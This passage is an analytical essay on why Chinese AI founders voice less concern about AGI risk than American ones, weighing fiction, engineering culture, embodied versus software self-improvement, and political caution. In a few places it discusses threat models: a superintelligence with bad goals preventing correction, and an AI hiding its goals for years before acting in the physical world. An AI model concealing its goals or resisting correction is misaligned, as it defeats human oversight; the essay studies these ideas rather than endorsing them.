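Older founders grew up reading Jin Yong, whose fifteen martial-arts novels run to nearly ten million words. Jack Ma has said that "every man must read Jin Yong." Under him, Alibaba employees took nicknames from the novels, and meeting rooms were named after places in them. The stories take place in the jianghu, a world of outcast fighters with its own loyalties and no reliable law. Wang thinks the novels taught founders how to make allies and build a reputation where it is hard to tell who holds power.

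Jin Yong's novels contain something like a dangerous technology, a manual of forbidden techniques for which several characters ruin themselves. But the harm falls mainly on the person who wanted the power and on his enemies, and a better-trained hero usually puts things right. Eddie Wu, who has been at Alibaba since its founding, used Kurzweil's vocabulary, not Jin Yong's, when he described superintelligence.

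*The Morning Star of Lingao* (临高启明), a novel that its readers have been writing together online for nearly two decades, deals more directly with technology. Wang describes its plot in *The Great Chinese Novel*, an article for *Wired*. An engineer at a state-owned company finds a wormhole to the late Ming dynasty, and he and more than 500 companions sail through it to start an industrial revolution 400 years early. Much of the pleasure is in getting the details right. The characters fight poverty, chaos and foreign invasion, and their remedy for all three is more and better machinery.

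Sinica Podcast's *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* calls the novel the founding text of the industrial party (工业党), a loose current of opinion rather than an organisation. Palladium's *China's Exit to Year Zero* (2021) traces it to young men on military and current-affairs message boards who held that industrialisation should be a universal value, like science and democracy. The nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong gave them the name only years later. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *Industrial Party*, they reason that nations that fall behind suffer, as China has before, and that China's leaders can prevent a repeat if they care more about research and industry than about less tangible political ideals.

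Similar ideas appear in other Chinese fiction. In *历史穿越小说中的宪制改革与世界想象*, 陈 compares two popular novels about modern people who travel back in time to reform imperial China. In *新宋*, the reformers introduce commerce, the rule of law and federalism, which 陈 connects with the liberal intellectuals of the 1980s. In *宰执天下*, they raise productivity and improve technology, which is the programme of the industrial party.

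The industrial party defined itself in an argument about how fast China should develop. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and killed 40 people, and many Chinese commentators asked whether the country was developing too fast. Members of the industrial party defended the railway programme and mocked their opponents as the "sentimental party". Someone who took the engineers' side would recognise a call to slow AI down until it is safe as a demand he had heard before, from people he distrusted.

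This is probably the most plausible way Chinese reading could have affected attitudes to AI risk, because the books concern the pace of technology and the consequences of falling behind. There is little evidence about the AI founders, though. *Lingao* may be a cult book among technologists, but none of the four founders has named it. Wang also thinks the worldview behind it may already appeal less to a younger generation that is tired of trying hard.

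### Whether fiction caused the fears

The best evidence against a strong effect from science fiction is that Musk had been reading it for about thirty years when Hassabis warned him over lunch about superintelligent machines, and the warning was still news to him. *The Terminator* was nearly thirty years old by then. Musk began to worry about AI because of one argument from a person who was building it, not because of the stories. The stories may still have made the argument easier to grasp, and the same may be true of Yudkowsky, who dates his belief in the singularity to a passage he read as a teenager in a collection of Vernor Vinge's stories.

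Science fiction has also travelled in both directions. Chinese founders read Asimov and watched *The Terminator*. The first volume of Liu's trilogy came out in English in 2014, and the New Statesman (2019) names Barack Obama and Mark Zuckerberg among its fans. Liu can't be the reason Zuckerberg doesn't share Amodei's fear of losing control, because Zuckerberg refused DeepMind's safety conditions before the English translation appeared.

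American and Chinese readers also use the dark forest differently. wrecka.ge's *Against the Dark Forest* discusses several Western writers who compare it to the public internet, which is so full of trolls and machine-written text that sensible people retreat into private groups. Chinese nationalists apply it to foreign policy. Zhang found that the most popular Zhihu answers to a question about Cheng Xin all compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. One of them, from the official account of the Communist Youth League, had more than 80,000 votes. Zhang concludes that the trilogy gave nationalists a creative language for "pre-existing beliefs". Henry Farrell makes a similar argument about Californian founders in *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, saying that they assemble a canon that reflects their own values.

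Science fiction isn't needed to explain why tech leaders fear their rivals. Liu Shengyu's complaint that competitors would crush him if he slowed down could come from Liu Cixin's idea of the dark forest, or from working at DeepSeek. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first, and no one attributes that fear to Liu Cixin's novels.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of films more directly in 2018, with an experiment inside a survey of Americans about fully autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. But viewers choose their own films, so prior attitudes could explain some of this, and opinions about weapons may not carry over to AGI. To isolate the effect of a novel, researchers would have to assign *The Dark Forest* or *The Player of Games* to engineers at random and question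 them before reading and some months later. Even a clear result among ordinary engineers would not show what persuaded a founder twenty years ago.

Fiction explains the vocabulary well. Chinese executives say "dimensional reduction strike" because Liu wrote it, and the phrase probably helps them picture a threat as a rival with better technology. Fiction explains the difference in beliefs about AGI risk much less well. The trilogy has made human extinction a familiar subject to a huge number of Chinese readers, so the founders' calm is unlikely to come from never having imagined it. They seem to lack a reason to expect their own machines to cause it, and the Americans got that reason mainly from essays and conversations.

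## The explanation from engineering-first culture

Another explanation is that Chinese founders think as engineers and treat AI as a tool, so they ask what it does, what it costs and where to install it. Someone with this outlook could read all of Bostrom's work and still not see how the fate of humanity relates to their job.

Ren Zhengfei, who founded the telecoms and chip company Huawei, expressed this outlook on 14 November 2025, when he met coaches and winners from an international programming contest. A coach from a Beijing university asked him how long AGI would take, and what young people should study if it was going to replace so many jobs. According to Huawei's minutes of the meeting, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), Ren gave no date but answered that Americans were pursuing AGI and ASI to work out what it means to be human and what society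 will become, while China was studying how to put AI to use. He looked forward to coal miners working in suits and ties because nobody would have to go underground.

Ren also left the thousand years after 2045 to sociologists and anthropologists, such as the historian Yuval Harari, and the next 10 to 20 years to visionaries and scientists. Huawei looks three to five years ahead. Its models can already sort coal 0.1 per cent more precisely or make a blast furnace 1 per cent more efficient, and such gains add up in a country that makes a billion tonnes of steel a year. Ren guessed that IT companies would create only 2 per cent of AI's value, and that the industries using it would create the other 98 per cent.

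Ren does think about near-term harms. He said AI had cut programmers' workload by about 30 per cent and might cut it by 60 or 70, and he wanted unmanned operations to advance slowly enough to keep society stable while laid-off workers retrained. Like Amodei, he sees a case for going slower, but his reason is jobs. When a student asked about quantum computers, which might one day break the world's encryption, he said Huawei would deal with that problem when it arose. That approach is sensible for problems people can fix after they appear, but Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with bad goals would stop anyone from correcting the problem.

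Ren was describing his own business as much as his country. Huawei sells equipment and software to mines, ports and hospitals, so its founder has good reason to think the value lies there. His contrast also leaves out the Chinese labs that aim to build AGI. Eight weeks after his remarks, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin gave keynotes, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

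### The "faith gap"

Instrumentalism about technology is the view that technology is a tool to judge by its uses, not a force with a direction of its own. In *Topology of "China AI"*, her conversation with the engineer H, Afra Wang says that Chinese tech culture is still fundamentally instrumentalist. People ask whether a product can ship, earn money or serve a strategic aim. In Silicon Valley, people talk about technology much as Kevin Kelly does, as something that evolves along its own path. Wang says the result in China is a "faith gap", in which few people seem to believe in AGI, by which she means superintelligence. She thinks founders mostly use the term because it brings them prestige and subsidies. In a public square at a government-led start-up centre in Shanghai, she saw a row of human-sized signs, each showing a different AI buzzword, including "AGI".

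H agreed. He thought Chinese AI suffered from "metaphysical poverty" because everyone was too busy building to ask what they were building, while Silicon Valley had too many philosopher kings. He could name only one person in the industry who was truly committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng, and he said Liang's belief rested on a technical conviction that AGI will have to be energy-efficient, like the human brain, which runs on very little power. This is why DeepSeek builds models that use only a small part of their network for each word.

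If Chinese founders really are instrumentalists, that could explain their calm. Tools hurt people when they break or when people misuse them, and the remedies are better quality control and laws for the users. The American fear is about a system that works very well but pursues a goal its makers never intended. That fear seems absurd to someone who thinks machines can't have goals.

But the two countries are not so clearly divided. Kelly's many Chinese followers have encountered the idea that technology is an independent force, and Zuckerberg talks about AI much as an instrumentalist would. Wang is also describing a lack of belief that superintelligence is coming, which is different from a lack of fear. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, for example, believes it is coming but has not publicly expressed fear of it.

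H also made a remark that doesn't fit the theory well. He said that in the months after ChatGPT appeared, practitioners like him had not yet developed "today's 'AI doom anxiety'". He may have meant the people he argued with on LessWrong more than his colleagues in China. Even so, at least one senior engineer at a large Chinese company treats the anxiety as familiar.

### Engineers and lawyers

Dan Wang, a Chinese-Canadian technology analyst, has given the best-known account of why Chinese leaders might think like engineers. In *Breakneck* (2025) he calls China an engineering state, "which can't stop itself from building", and America a lawyerly society, "which blocks everything it can", as quoted by Econlib. His evidence is politicians' education. In 2002 all nine members of the Politburo's standing committee had trained as engineers. Five of the last ten American presidents went to law school,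 and between half and two-thirds of members of Congress have law degrees, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Engineers vs Lawyers*.

He also criticizes the engineers, arguing that they treat society as one more thing to build. His main example of the harm this does is the one-child policy, which he calls "rural terrorism" in a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *China vs America*. On this reading, a Chinese official who hears that AI is dangerous will want a specification and a schedule, and so would the industrial party.

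As an explanation of beliefs about AGI, though, the thesis concerns the wrong people. It compares two governing classes, but the American warnings came from scientists and programmers who were building the technology as fast as they could, not from lawyers in Congress. In Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang call the contrast a false dichotomy, because law is a crucial feature of American capitalism. They add that commentators explained Japan's success in the same way forty years ago. Dan Wang replied that they seemed not to have read the book. The Japan example is still a useful reminder that people can easily invent an explanation from national character once they know how things turned out.

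He does discuss AI founders in *2025 letter*, one of his long annual essays. Chinese founders, he writes, mostly talk about AI as something to harness, not as "a fickle power that might threaten all". His source is a ChinaTalk dialogue about whether Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, so his evidence is again partly about the state. He explains Silicon Valley's talk about AI by a book and the closed circle of people who share its ideas, and doesn't mention lawyers. The talk made more sense to him, he writes, once he had learned Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology large enough to dominate the world. At parties in San Francisco, guests told him that nobody needed to worry about manufacturing or climate change because AI would solve both. He calls San Francisco and Beijing the two most insular cities he has lived in.

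### Nathan Lambert's visits to Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, questioned Chinese researchers directly when he toured their labs with a group of writers and researchers in late April and early May 2026. He described the trip in his newsletter, Interconnects. He visited Alibaba's Beijing campus and, over the next 36 hours, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tsinghua, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai. Many of the core contributors he met were still students. He admired their willingness to do unglamorous work and the absence of the quarrels over credit that he knew from American labs.

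Lambert also asked the Chinese researchers about AI's economic effects, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. They were far less likely than their American counterparts to have developed opinions on these subjects or to want to influence them. He wrote that the questions met with simple confusion. "It's a category error to them," he concluded, meaning that they thought the questions didn't apply to their kind of work. One researcher answered by citing Dan Wang's contrast between engineers and lawyers. This shows that the theory is popular in Beijing, but repeating a flattering description of one's own country isn't independent evidence for it.

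Lambert first attributed the reluctance to extreme humility, writing that these scientists didn't want to comment on matters they weren't informed about. On 7 May he withdrew this explanation. He wrote that humility could still play a part, but that the habit also came from the system that had raised and trained them, which doesn't encourage people to debate how society should be organised. He kept the remark about a category error, although it fits poorly with the new explanation. Scientists who have learned not to discuss a question may have thought about it a great deal, while those who find it meaningless have no opinion to hide. A visitor probably couldn't tell the difference, since both would respond with the same blank look.

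In a reply beneath the essay, a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs on the tour said rivalry between Chinese labs was real, and that Lambert had perhaps missed it because people didn't want to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, saying this also requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and an understanding of society, politics and morality. The reader added that "a pure engineering mindset" and power often overwhelm these broader views in practice. Nobody has verified who wrote the reply. If it is genuine, the engineering culture exists, but at least one person inside it has asked questions that people in such a culture supposedly don't ask.

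The tour was a poor setting for finding others. Afra Wang, who was also on it, writes in *Mandate of AI* that nearly every company took the group to a conference room for a long, formal question-and-answer session. She thinks Lambert's observation is accurate but calls the appeal to an engineering temperament "culturally essentialist", and argues instead that the state has reserved questions about the future for itself. The researchers Lambert met also said that their companies' business was not their problem. That looks more like a narrow idea of one's job, common among junior staff anywhere, than a philosophy of technology. One of them did have a strong opinion about AI's social effects. He said he had thought of becoming a professor, but that AI had solved education and students would have no reason to talk to him.

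### Software loops and robot loops

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab proposes a difference that doesn't depend on temperament. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Qian writes that American and Chinese scientists often expect AGI to arrive by different routes. The leading American labs expect it to come through recursive self-improvement in software, and Altman is aiming to have AI in 2028 that builds its next generation without human help.

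Many Chinese scientists instead expect intelligence to need a body. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, says a company first builds a "brain" that can handle language, recognise images and predict what will happen in the physical world, then gives it hands and feet. The system then learns in a loop, acting, observing the result and correcting itself. Eddie Wu argues that written data can't complete such a loop, because it contains only what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this kind of research at Tsinghua in the 1980s, thinks AI must learn first by talking with people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally by acting in the real one.

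The difference matters because of how long each round takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every round makes a system 10 per cent more capable. If a round takes a week, because the system only has to write and test code, then after a year it is about 140 times as capable:

1.1⁵² ≈ 142

If a round takes three months, because robots have to try things out in factories and kitchens, the gain over the same year is less than half:

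1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46

In Bostrom's equation, having a body limits O, the effort that goes into improving the system. A smarter machine may write code faster, but a physical trial, such as dropping a cup, takes as long as before. If these trials are the bottleneck, intelligence grows steadily instead of exploding, and people have time to notice and correct a bad goal. This picture could plausibly make people calmer, though Qian, who is writing mainly about strategy, doesn't claim that it does. Afra Wang adds that when AI is imagined with a body, it remains a tool that people deploy in factories, in hospitals and on roads.

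The slow loop addresses only part of the American worry. Ten thousand robots can gather ten thousand hours of experience in an hour and share it. A system could hide its goals for years as well as for weeks, and by the end of this process it would be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the scientists Qian cites on embodied AI, expect AGI to need a body, yet both co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI.

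Qian also found labs whose work doesn't match the theory. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the recordings back into their training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating programming saves money and time whatever a company believes about AGI, so it can build much of the American loop without accepting the theory behind it.

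Since Qian wrote, two of the four founders have also moved closer to the theory of recursive self-improvement. Liang's staircase puts self-improving models before robots, the reverse of the order in the embodied view. Zhipu, whose chief executive Qian quotes on the robot loop, now names recursive self-improvement as its aim. If believing in a slow loop kept these founders calm, adopting the fast one should have made them more worried. Neither has said publicly that it did. They have had only months to change their minds, and we can't tell what they think from their silence, but there is no sign so far that they would have been much more afraid without their belief in a slow loop.

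Scarce chips may explain part of the theory's appeal. If AGI comes through software alone, the side with more computing power will probably get there first, and American export controls have left Chinese companies with less of it. The theory gives more weight to robots and factories, where China is ahead, and implies a longer route to AGI, which would give Chinese chips time to improve. Qian makes the same point about Americans, whose idea of AGI reflects having plenty of chips and less manufacturing. The shortage can't have created the theory, since Zhang Bo was working on it decades before the controls, but it could have made it more popular. The labs also still act as if chips matter. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports Ren's prediction of a surplus of computing power, but Lambert found every lab desperate for more Nvidia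 chips.

### American engineers before the networks reached them

Most of the Americans who warn about AI have the same kind of technical training as the Chinese who don't. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, Sutskever is a computer scientist, and Altman studied computer science until he dropped out. That training didn't stop any of them from asking about the fate of humanity. Afra Wang might answer that the best Western founders are more than engineers. She mentions Hassabis, who combines neuroscience, philosophy and game design, and doubts that any country's institutions can produce such people systematically, least of all China's. But hardly any of the worried researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI have a background like his, and most are programmers and mathematicians who would fit in at DeepSeek.

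The explanation from engineering culture can also be circular. If the only evidence that Chinese researchers have such a culture is that they don't ask about catastrophe, the culture can't explain why they don't ask. To avoid this problem, someone would have to measure the culture by something other than talk about AI, such as attitudes to nuclear power or gene editing, and then show that it predicts who worries about AGI.

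American engineers used to react much as Lambert's hosts did, so their history provides another kind of rough test. Gebru remembers that many AI researchers laughed at Musk's warnings. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who ran Baidu's California lab, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei was reading Altman's drafts on superhuman machines that year. He had the same employer and profession as Ng and much the same evidence, but he also had friends in effective altruism.

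An engineering-first attitude is probably what most AI researchers start with in any country. In California, the three networks spent fifteen years giving researchers a reason to think differently, while almost nobody did so in China. On this view, the engineering explanation is compatible with the lineage explanation, because it describes the attitude that the networks changed in California. China's schools and its limits on public debate may well also have made that attitude harder to change there.

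People who have moved between the two countries could show how much of the difference in attitudes is due to upbringing. Dan Wang notes that a large share of the researchers at American labs took degrees at Chinese universities. Some have returned to China, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent. If engineers from Tsinghua are still calm about AGI risk after five years at Anthropic, their education probably matters more than their colleagues do. Coming to worry as much as their colleagues would suggest that the workplace matters more, though a survey would also have to ask what they thought before they applied, in case they were already worried.

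## Political caution and commercial interest: the case that the difference is in speech

The lineage and engineering explanations both assume that Chinese founders say little about AGI risk because they worry little about it. On the rival view, their silence is almost no evidence of what they believe, because they have political and commercial reasons to keep quiet whether or not they are worried. Statements by outspoken executives may also be unreliable, since an executive can promise superintelligence to please investors or warn of catastrophe to impress legislators without believing it.

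### The "mandate of AI"

Afra Wang set out the political half of this view in *Mandate of AI* in May 2026, after touring the Chinese labs with Lambert. She argues that every society settles who defines the future long before it settles who builds it. In Silicon Valley the industry defines it, above all its richest leaders, while in China the state does, with AI companies among its instruments. The state has already decided in its national plans that AI is mainly for upgrading the rest of industry. An unwritten social contract leaves the hardest questions, such as what AI will do to jobs, equality and the meaning of human life, to the state and the academic institutions it funds. A Chinese executive who speculated in public about the fate of humanity would be taking on their role.

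Wang's evidence is what she heard on the tour. When the visitors asked about AGI, researchers kept giving the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Robotics founders said they hoped to relieve the labour shortage, and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree said he builds humanoids because it makes money. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say", since hoping to be replaced by AI is a safe thing to tell foreigners who are taking notes.

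The state can also enforce the contract. Shortly before the tour, regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese origins, and a national fund created to finance chip-making became the lead investor in DeepSeek. A founder who needs the state's approval to sell his company, or has it as a shareholder, has good reason to keep his public remarks close to the official plan.

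But Wang's argument only partly supports the rival view. As she describes it, the contract determines what companies should think about as well as what they should say. If researchers have worries and hide them, beliefs in the two countries may well be the same. If researchers have learned that such questions aren't theirs to consider, and so never form an opinion, beliefs differ because of politics. Lambert's corrected explanation, that the system which trained these researchers discourages debate about society, fits either possibility.

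Some other remarks on the tour are slight evidence that Chinese tech leaders aren't hiding a fear of AI. One founder told the group that companies had to buy Huawei's chips but that his didn't use them. Another said China's best people were still leaving the country. Neither remark would please an official, but both men made them to foreigners who agreed in effect to leave out their names. Someone could have mentioned a fear of AI on the same terms. Wang doesn't report anyone doing so, although businessmen complain about chips and staff more readily than they talk about extinction.

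### Jack Ma, Wang Xing and the crackdown

Chinese founders learned caution partly from what happened to Jack Ma. On 24 October 2020 he addressed a summit of bankers and regulators in Shanghai, the day after Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, priced the largest stock-market listing in history. He admitted he had been torn about whether to speak. According to Interconnected's translation, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much risk banks may take, to a club for the elderly. He also said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) highlights his complaint about "outdated supervision" that stifled innovation.

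Ant was due to start trading on 5 November, but regulators stopped the $37 billion listing that week. Wei (2020), in *Use Ant Group's IPO Suspension to Reflect on Its Social and Market*, calls this an assertion of authority, possibly in response to the speech. The title of Chandler and McGregor (2020), *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, suggests that Ma's words were only part of the reason. The exact cause hardly mattered to other founders, because China's most famous businessman had criticised regulators and lost a listing within two weeks.

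The crackdown soon widened. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion (City AM, *Rhyme or treason*) and began a campaign against what they called the disorderly expansion of capital. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York and immediately faced a security investigation that ended in a $1.2 billion fine. New rules on private tutoring quickly destroyed most of the online education business.

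Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, got into trouble for posting a poem. He posted it on 6 May 2021 on a small social media site he had founded, according to Daily Sabah. The 1,100-year-old poem mocks the first emperor of China, who burned books to silence scholars and whose dynasty then fell to rebels who couldn't read. Many people took the post as a criticism of the government. *A Chinese tech billionaire's musings about a 1,100 year-old poem cost him* (Chandler and Barrett, 2021) reports that he deleted it and explained that he had been thinking about business, where the most dangerous rivals are often not the obvious ones. Meituan still lost $16.5 billion of its market value the following Monday, about $1.5 billion of it his own. Officials then summoned him and told him to keep a low profile, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China orders billionaire to lie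 low after poem post sparks fury* (2021). Musk, by contrast, had insulted American regulators for years, and investors seemed to like him more for it.

These events explain why a Chinese founder would avoid criticising the government. They explain silence about AI risk less well, because Ma got into trouble for almost the opposite of warning about risk. He had complained that the world talked more and more about controlling risk and hardly at all about development, and had said that reducing risk to zero is often the biggest risk. A founder who asked for stricter control of AI would be agreeing with the regulators' instincts. But Ma had also said that people like him had "the responsibility to think about the future", a role that Afra Wang says companies do not have. If founders concluded from his fall that businessmen shouldn't lecture the state on large questions, that lesson would apply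 to AI risk too.

Political caution also doesn't explain why no Chinese founder as famous as Musk or Altman warned about superhuman AI before the crackdown, though it can explain why none has started since. Musk and Altman were giving such warnings in 2014 and 2015, when Chinese entrepreneurs spoke far more freely than they did after 2020. Ma shared a stage with Musk in Shanghai in 2019 and said he didn't see AI as a threat.

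The pressure has eased since then. In December 2024 Ma gave a rare speech at Ant's twentieth anniversary and used it to promote AI (Chen, 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). Early in 2025 Liang Wenfeng met both the premier and Xi Jinping. One of the two voices in a ChinaTalk debate reads these meetings as a signal that the crackdown was over, but adds that an earlier premier courted Ma in 2013 and that this didn't protect him later.

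### Equal beliefs and unequal speech: an invented example

Suppose that 40 per cent of AI executives in each of two countries hold the risk belief. This example is invented, and so are all its numbers. In country A, 75 per cent of the believers say so in public, while in country B only 10 per cent do, and nobody claims a belief they don't have. The share of executives who warn in public is then

A: 0.40 × 0.75 = 30 per cent

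B: 0.40 × 0.10 = 4 per cent

A newspaper reader would conclude that executives in A are far more worried than those in B, although the two groups are equally worried. One person's silence is also weaker evidence of disbelief in B than in A. In A, 70 per cent of executives are silent, and only one in seven of those secretly holds the belief. In B, 96 per cent are silent, and 37.5 per cent of them hold it, nearly the same share as among all executives. An executive's silence in B should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of what he thinks.

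But the same public rates can come from a real difference in belief. If only 5.3 per cent of executives in B held the belief, and they were as outspoken as those in A, 4 per cent of B's executives would still warn in public.

| Invented case | Hold the risk belief | Believers who say so | Warn in public | Believers among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 75% | 30% | 14% |
| Country B, cautious | 40% | 10% | 4% | 37.5% |
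| Country B, unworried | 5.3% | 75% | 4% | 1.4% |

Counting public statements can't distinguish between the last two rows. That requires independent evidence of how freely believers speak, or anonymous answers. Without such evidence, the rival view is only a possibility.

### Eddie Wu's superintelligence speech

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave the clearest example of a Chinese executive saying more than he had to. He devoted his keynote at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025 to the road to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Afra Wang, who published an English transcript, considers it the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously preached superintelligence.

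Wu divided AI's development into three stages. In the first, AI learns from humans by training on the written record of their knowledge, and becomes able to converse and then to reason. In the second, AI assists humans by acting in the world. It breaks a complicated goal into steps, uses software and devices as tools, and writes its own code, so anyone can get a program built by describing it in ordinary language.

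Wu thought AI would need two breakthroughs to reach the third stage, in which it surpasses humans. The first is direct access to raw data from the physical world, instead of mostly summaries made by people. The second is the ability to learn by itself, which includes building the systems to retrain itself and improving its own design. Each action gives it feedback for a small adjustment, and millions of adjustments add up to an early form of ASI. For example, a carmaker now plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, but an ASI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a much better one.

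Amodei wants the law to limit how fast the third stage proceeds. Wu mentioned no danger in that stage and went on to describe what Alibaba would sell. He said large models would be the operating system of the new era and Alibaba Cloud would supply the computing power. The company was investing 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years.

Afra Wang thinks the speech was sincere. Wu, one of Alibaba's eighteen founders, is known as a reserved, technical man who seldom speaks in public, and he did not make a habit of grand predictions. He had said something similar in February 2025, when he called AGI the company's ultimate goal. The ChinaTalk editor who introduced Wang's column agreed that Wu seemed sincere, but thought the share price was probably the bigger reason for the speech. Investors everywhere were rewarding companies that promised to spend heavily on AI, which gave Alibaba's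 managers a strong financial reason to talk this way.

Investors did reward him. Alibaba's shares rose that day to their highest level in nearly four years (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Semafor's *Alibaba shares soar on AI spending boost* (2025) calls the emphasis on superintelligence a rare turn for Chinese tech. But Fortune (2025) had already reported the 380 billion yuan pledge in February, and the news in September was that Alibaba would soon add to it. Investors could welcome that without caring whether ASI ever arrives, because the same data centres earn money from ordinary cloud customers.

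In February Wu had reasoned that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine able to do most of what people do would create the largest industry on earth. He could believe this and also know that shareholders like to hear it, so the two readings are compatible. The spending is better evidence than the speech because it commits money, but it shows confidence in demand for AI, not necessarily in superintelligence.

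Neither reading shows whether Wu thinks ASI could be dangerous. He was speaking to prospective computing customers at a trade conference, where even a speaker worried about catastrophe would probably not mention it. American executives also leave it out of product launches, but they discuss it in essays and interviews, and Wu writes few essays and gives few interviews. The speech does narrow the political explanation. Wu got into no known trouble for it, so by 2025 the state was evidently letting executives present some large visions of the future, at least optimistic ones.

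### "AGI" as a label for subsidies

Companies that want state funding have a more routine reason to talk about AGI, which is to describe their work in the words that officials use. The industry ministry's funding round listed 通用人工智能 next to the metaverse, and Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong each announced AGI initiatives that pooled computing power and data for research on large models. The sceptic in the ChinaTalk debate points out that the fine print was mostly about healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. In January 2025 the Bank of China launched a programme worth 1 trillion yuan over five years for the whole AI industry, including robots, drones and new materials.

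Afra Wang's impression that founders use the term "AGI" for prestige and subsidies fits these incentives, as does Zhu Song-Chun's remark that most people at companies use it to raise money. Both know the industry well, but neither has shown that a company's choice of words won it a particular grant. Their suspicion also fits some people less well than others. DeepSeek had no outside investors when Liang Wenfeng first named AGI as its goal, so he was not using the word to please investors.

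A Chinese company can gain money and standing by saying that AGI is near, but no ministry is known to pay companies for saying that it might escape control. Public statements in China could therefore overstate how many executives believe AGI is coming and understate how many fear it.

### The same suspicion about American warnings

Chinese state media say that American executives have an incentive to sound afraid. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September 2026, and China Daily compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) claims that their real motive was to keep dominating the market. It notes that the same companies were still buying computing power, releasing models, preparing to sell shares and trying to shape the rules. Regulation can help established companies keep their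 position because they can often afford to comply when newcomers can't.

The invented example can be extended to include this charge. If a fifth of the executives in country A who don't hold the risk belief warned about it anyway, they would add another 12 per cent of all executives to the 30 per cent who warn sincerely. That would widen the gap between the two countries, and nearly a third of the warnings in A would be insincere.

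The usual reply is that Musk, Altman and Amodei all worried about AGI risk before they had AI companies to protect. This reply is weaker for executives and employees who first warned about it after 2022, when the companies had become valuable and such warnings had become fashionable.

A long-held belief can come to serve its holder's interests. Amodei may sincerely fear a loss of control and also favour remedies that suit Anthropic, such as tighter limits on chip sales to China. A warning is better evidence of what the speaker believes when the remedy hurts the speaker's own interests. Altman says that slowing down internally put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal, though only OpenAI knows how large it was.

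American executives also take a political risk when they warn about AI. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that President Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" in a September 2026 call with Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and said the critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China. Executives whose companies depend on federal goodwill kept warning anyway. This suggests that several of them mean what they say. It doesn't show that they would speak as freely in Shanghai, because a president's scorn is much milder than losing a $37 billion listing.

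### What Chinese labs say to each other and to visitors

Three accounts from 2025 and 2026 come closer to the views of people inside the Chinese industry. The first is a ChinaTalk debate from early 2025, in which an anonymous author has a Believer and a Skeptic argue over whether China is racing to build AGI. The Believer points to the founders' declarations, state funding and the investor Allen Zhu, who had called believers in AGI delusional but later said that DeepSeek was almost converting him. The Skeptic answers that Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Skeptic adds that China had enough chips for several very large clusters but had scattered them over many small ones, which suggests that no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

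The author sides with the Skeptic, mainly for lack of clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. According to the author, founders such as Liang and Yang dreamed of AGI, while officials wanted practical results. The debate is about intentions and timelines, so it doesn't show who fears AGI. But the Believer does make one relevant argument, which is that some prominent Chinese thinkers have warned about existential risk, and nobody would worry about that without believing that extremely powerful AI is possible, though people can believe it's possible without worrying. The Believer also quotes Tang Jie as saying that Zhipu was doing research on superintelligence and "superalignment", a term for keeping machines smarter than people under human control. A company wouldn't need that research if it were sure such machines would obey.

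At the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026, where industry figures spoke mainly to a Chinese audience, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot described a conversation with Kimi, his company's model. He said AGI development should continue because giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. One of the four founders therefore knows there is a case for stopping out of fear, and rejects it. That doesn't mean he thinks the danger is negligible, since Amodei also rejects a pause even though he is afraid.

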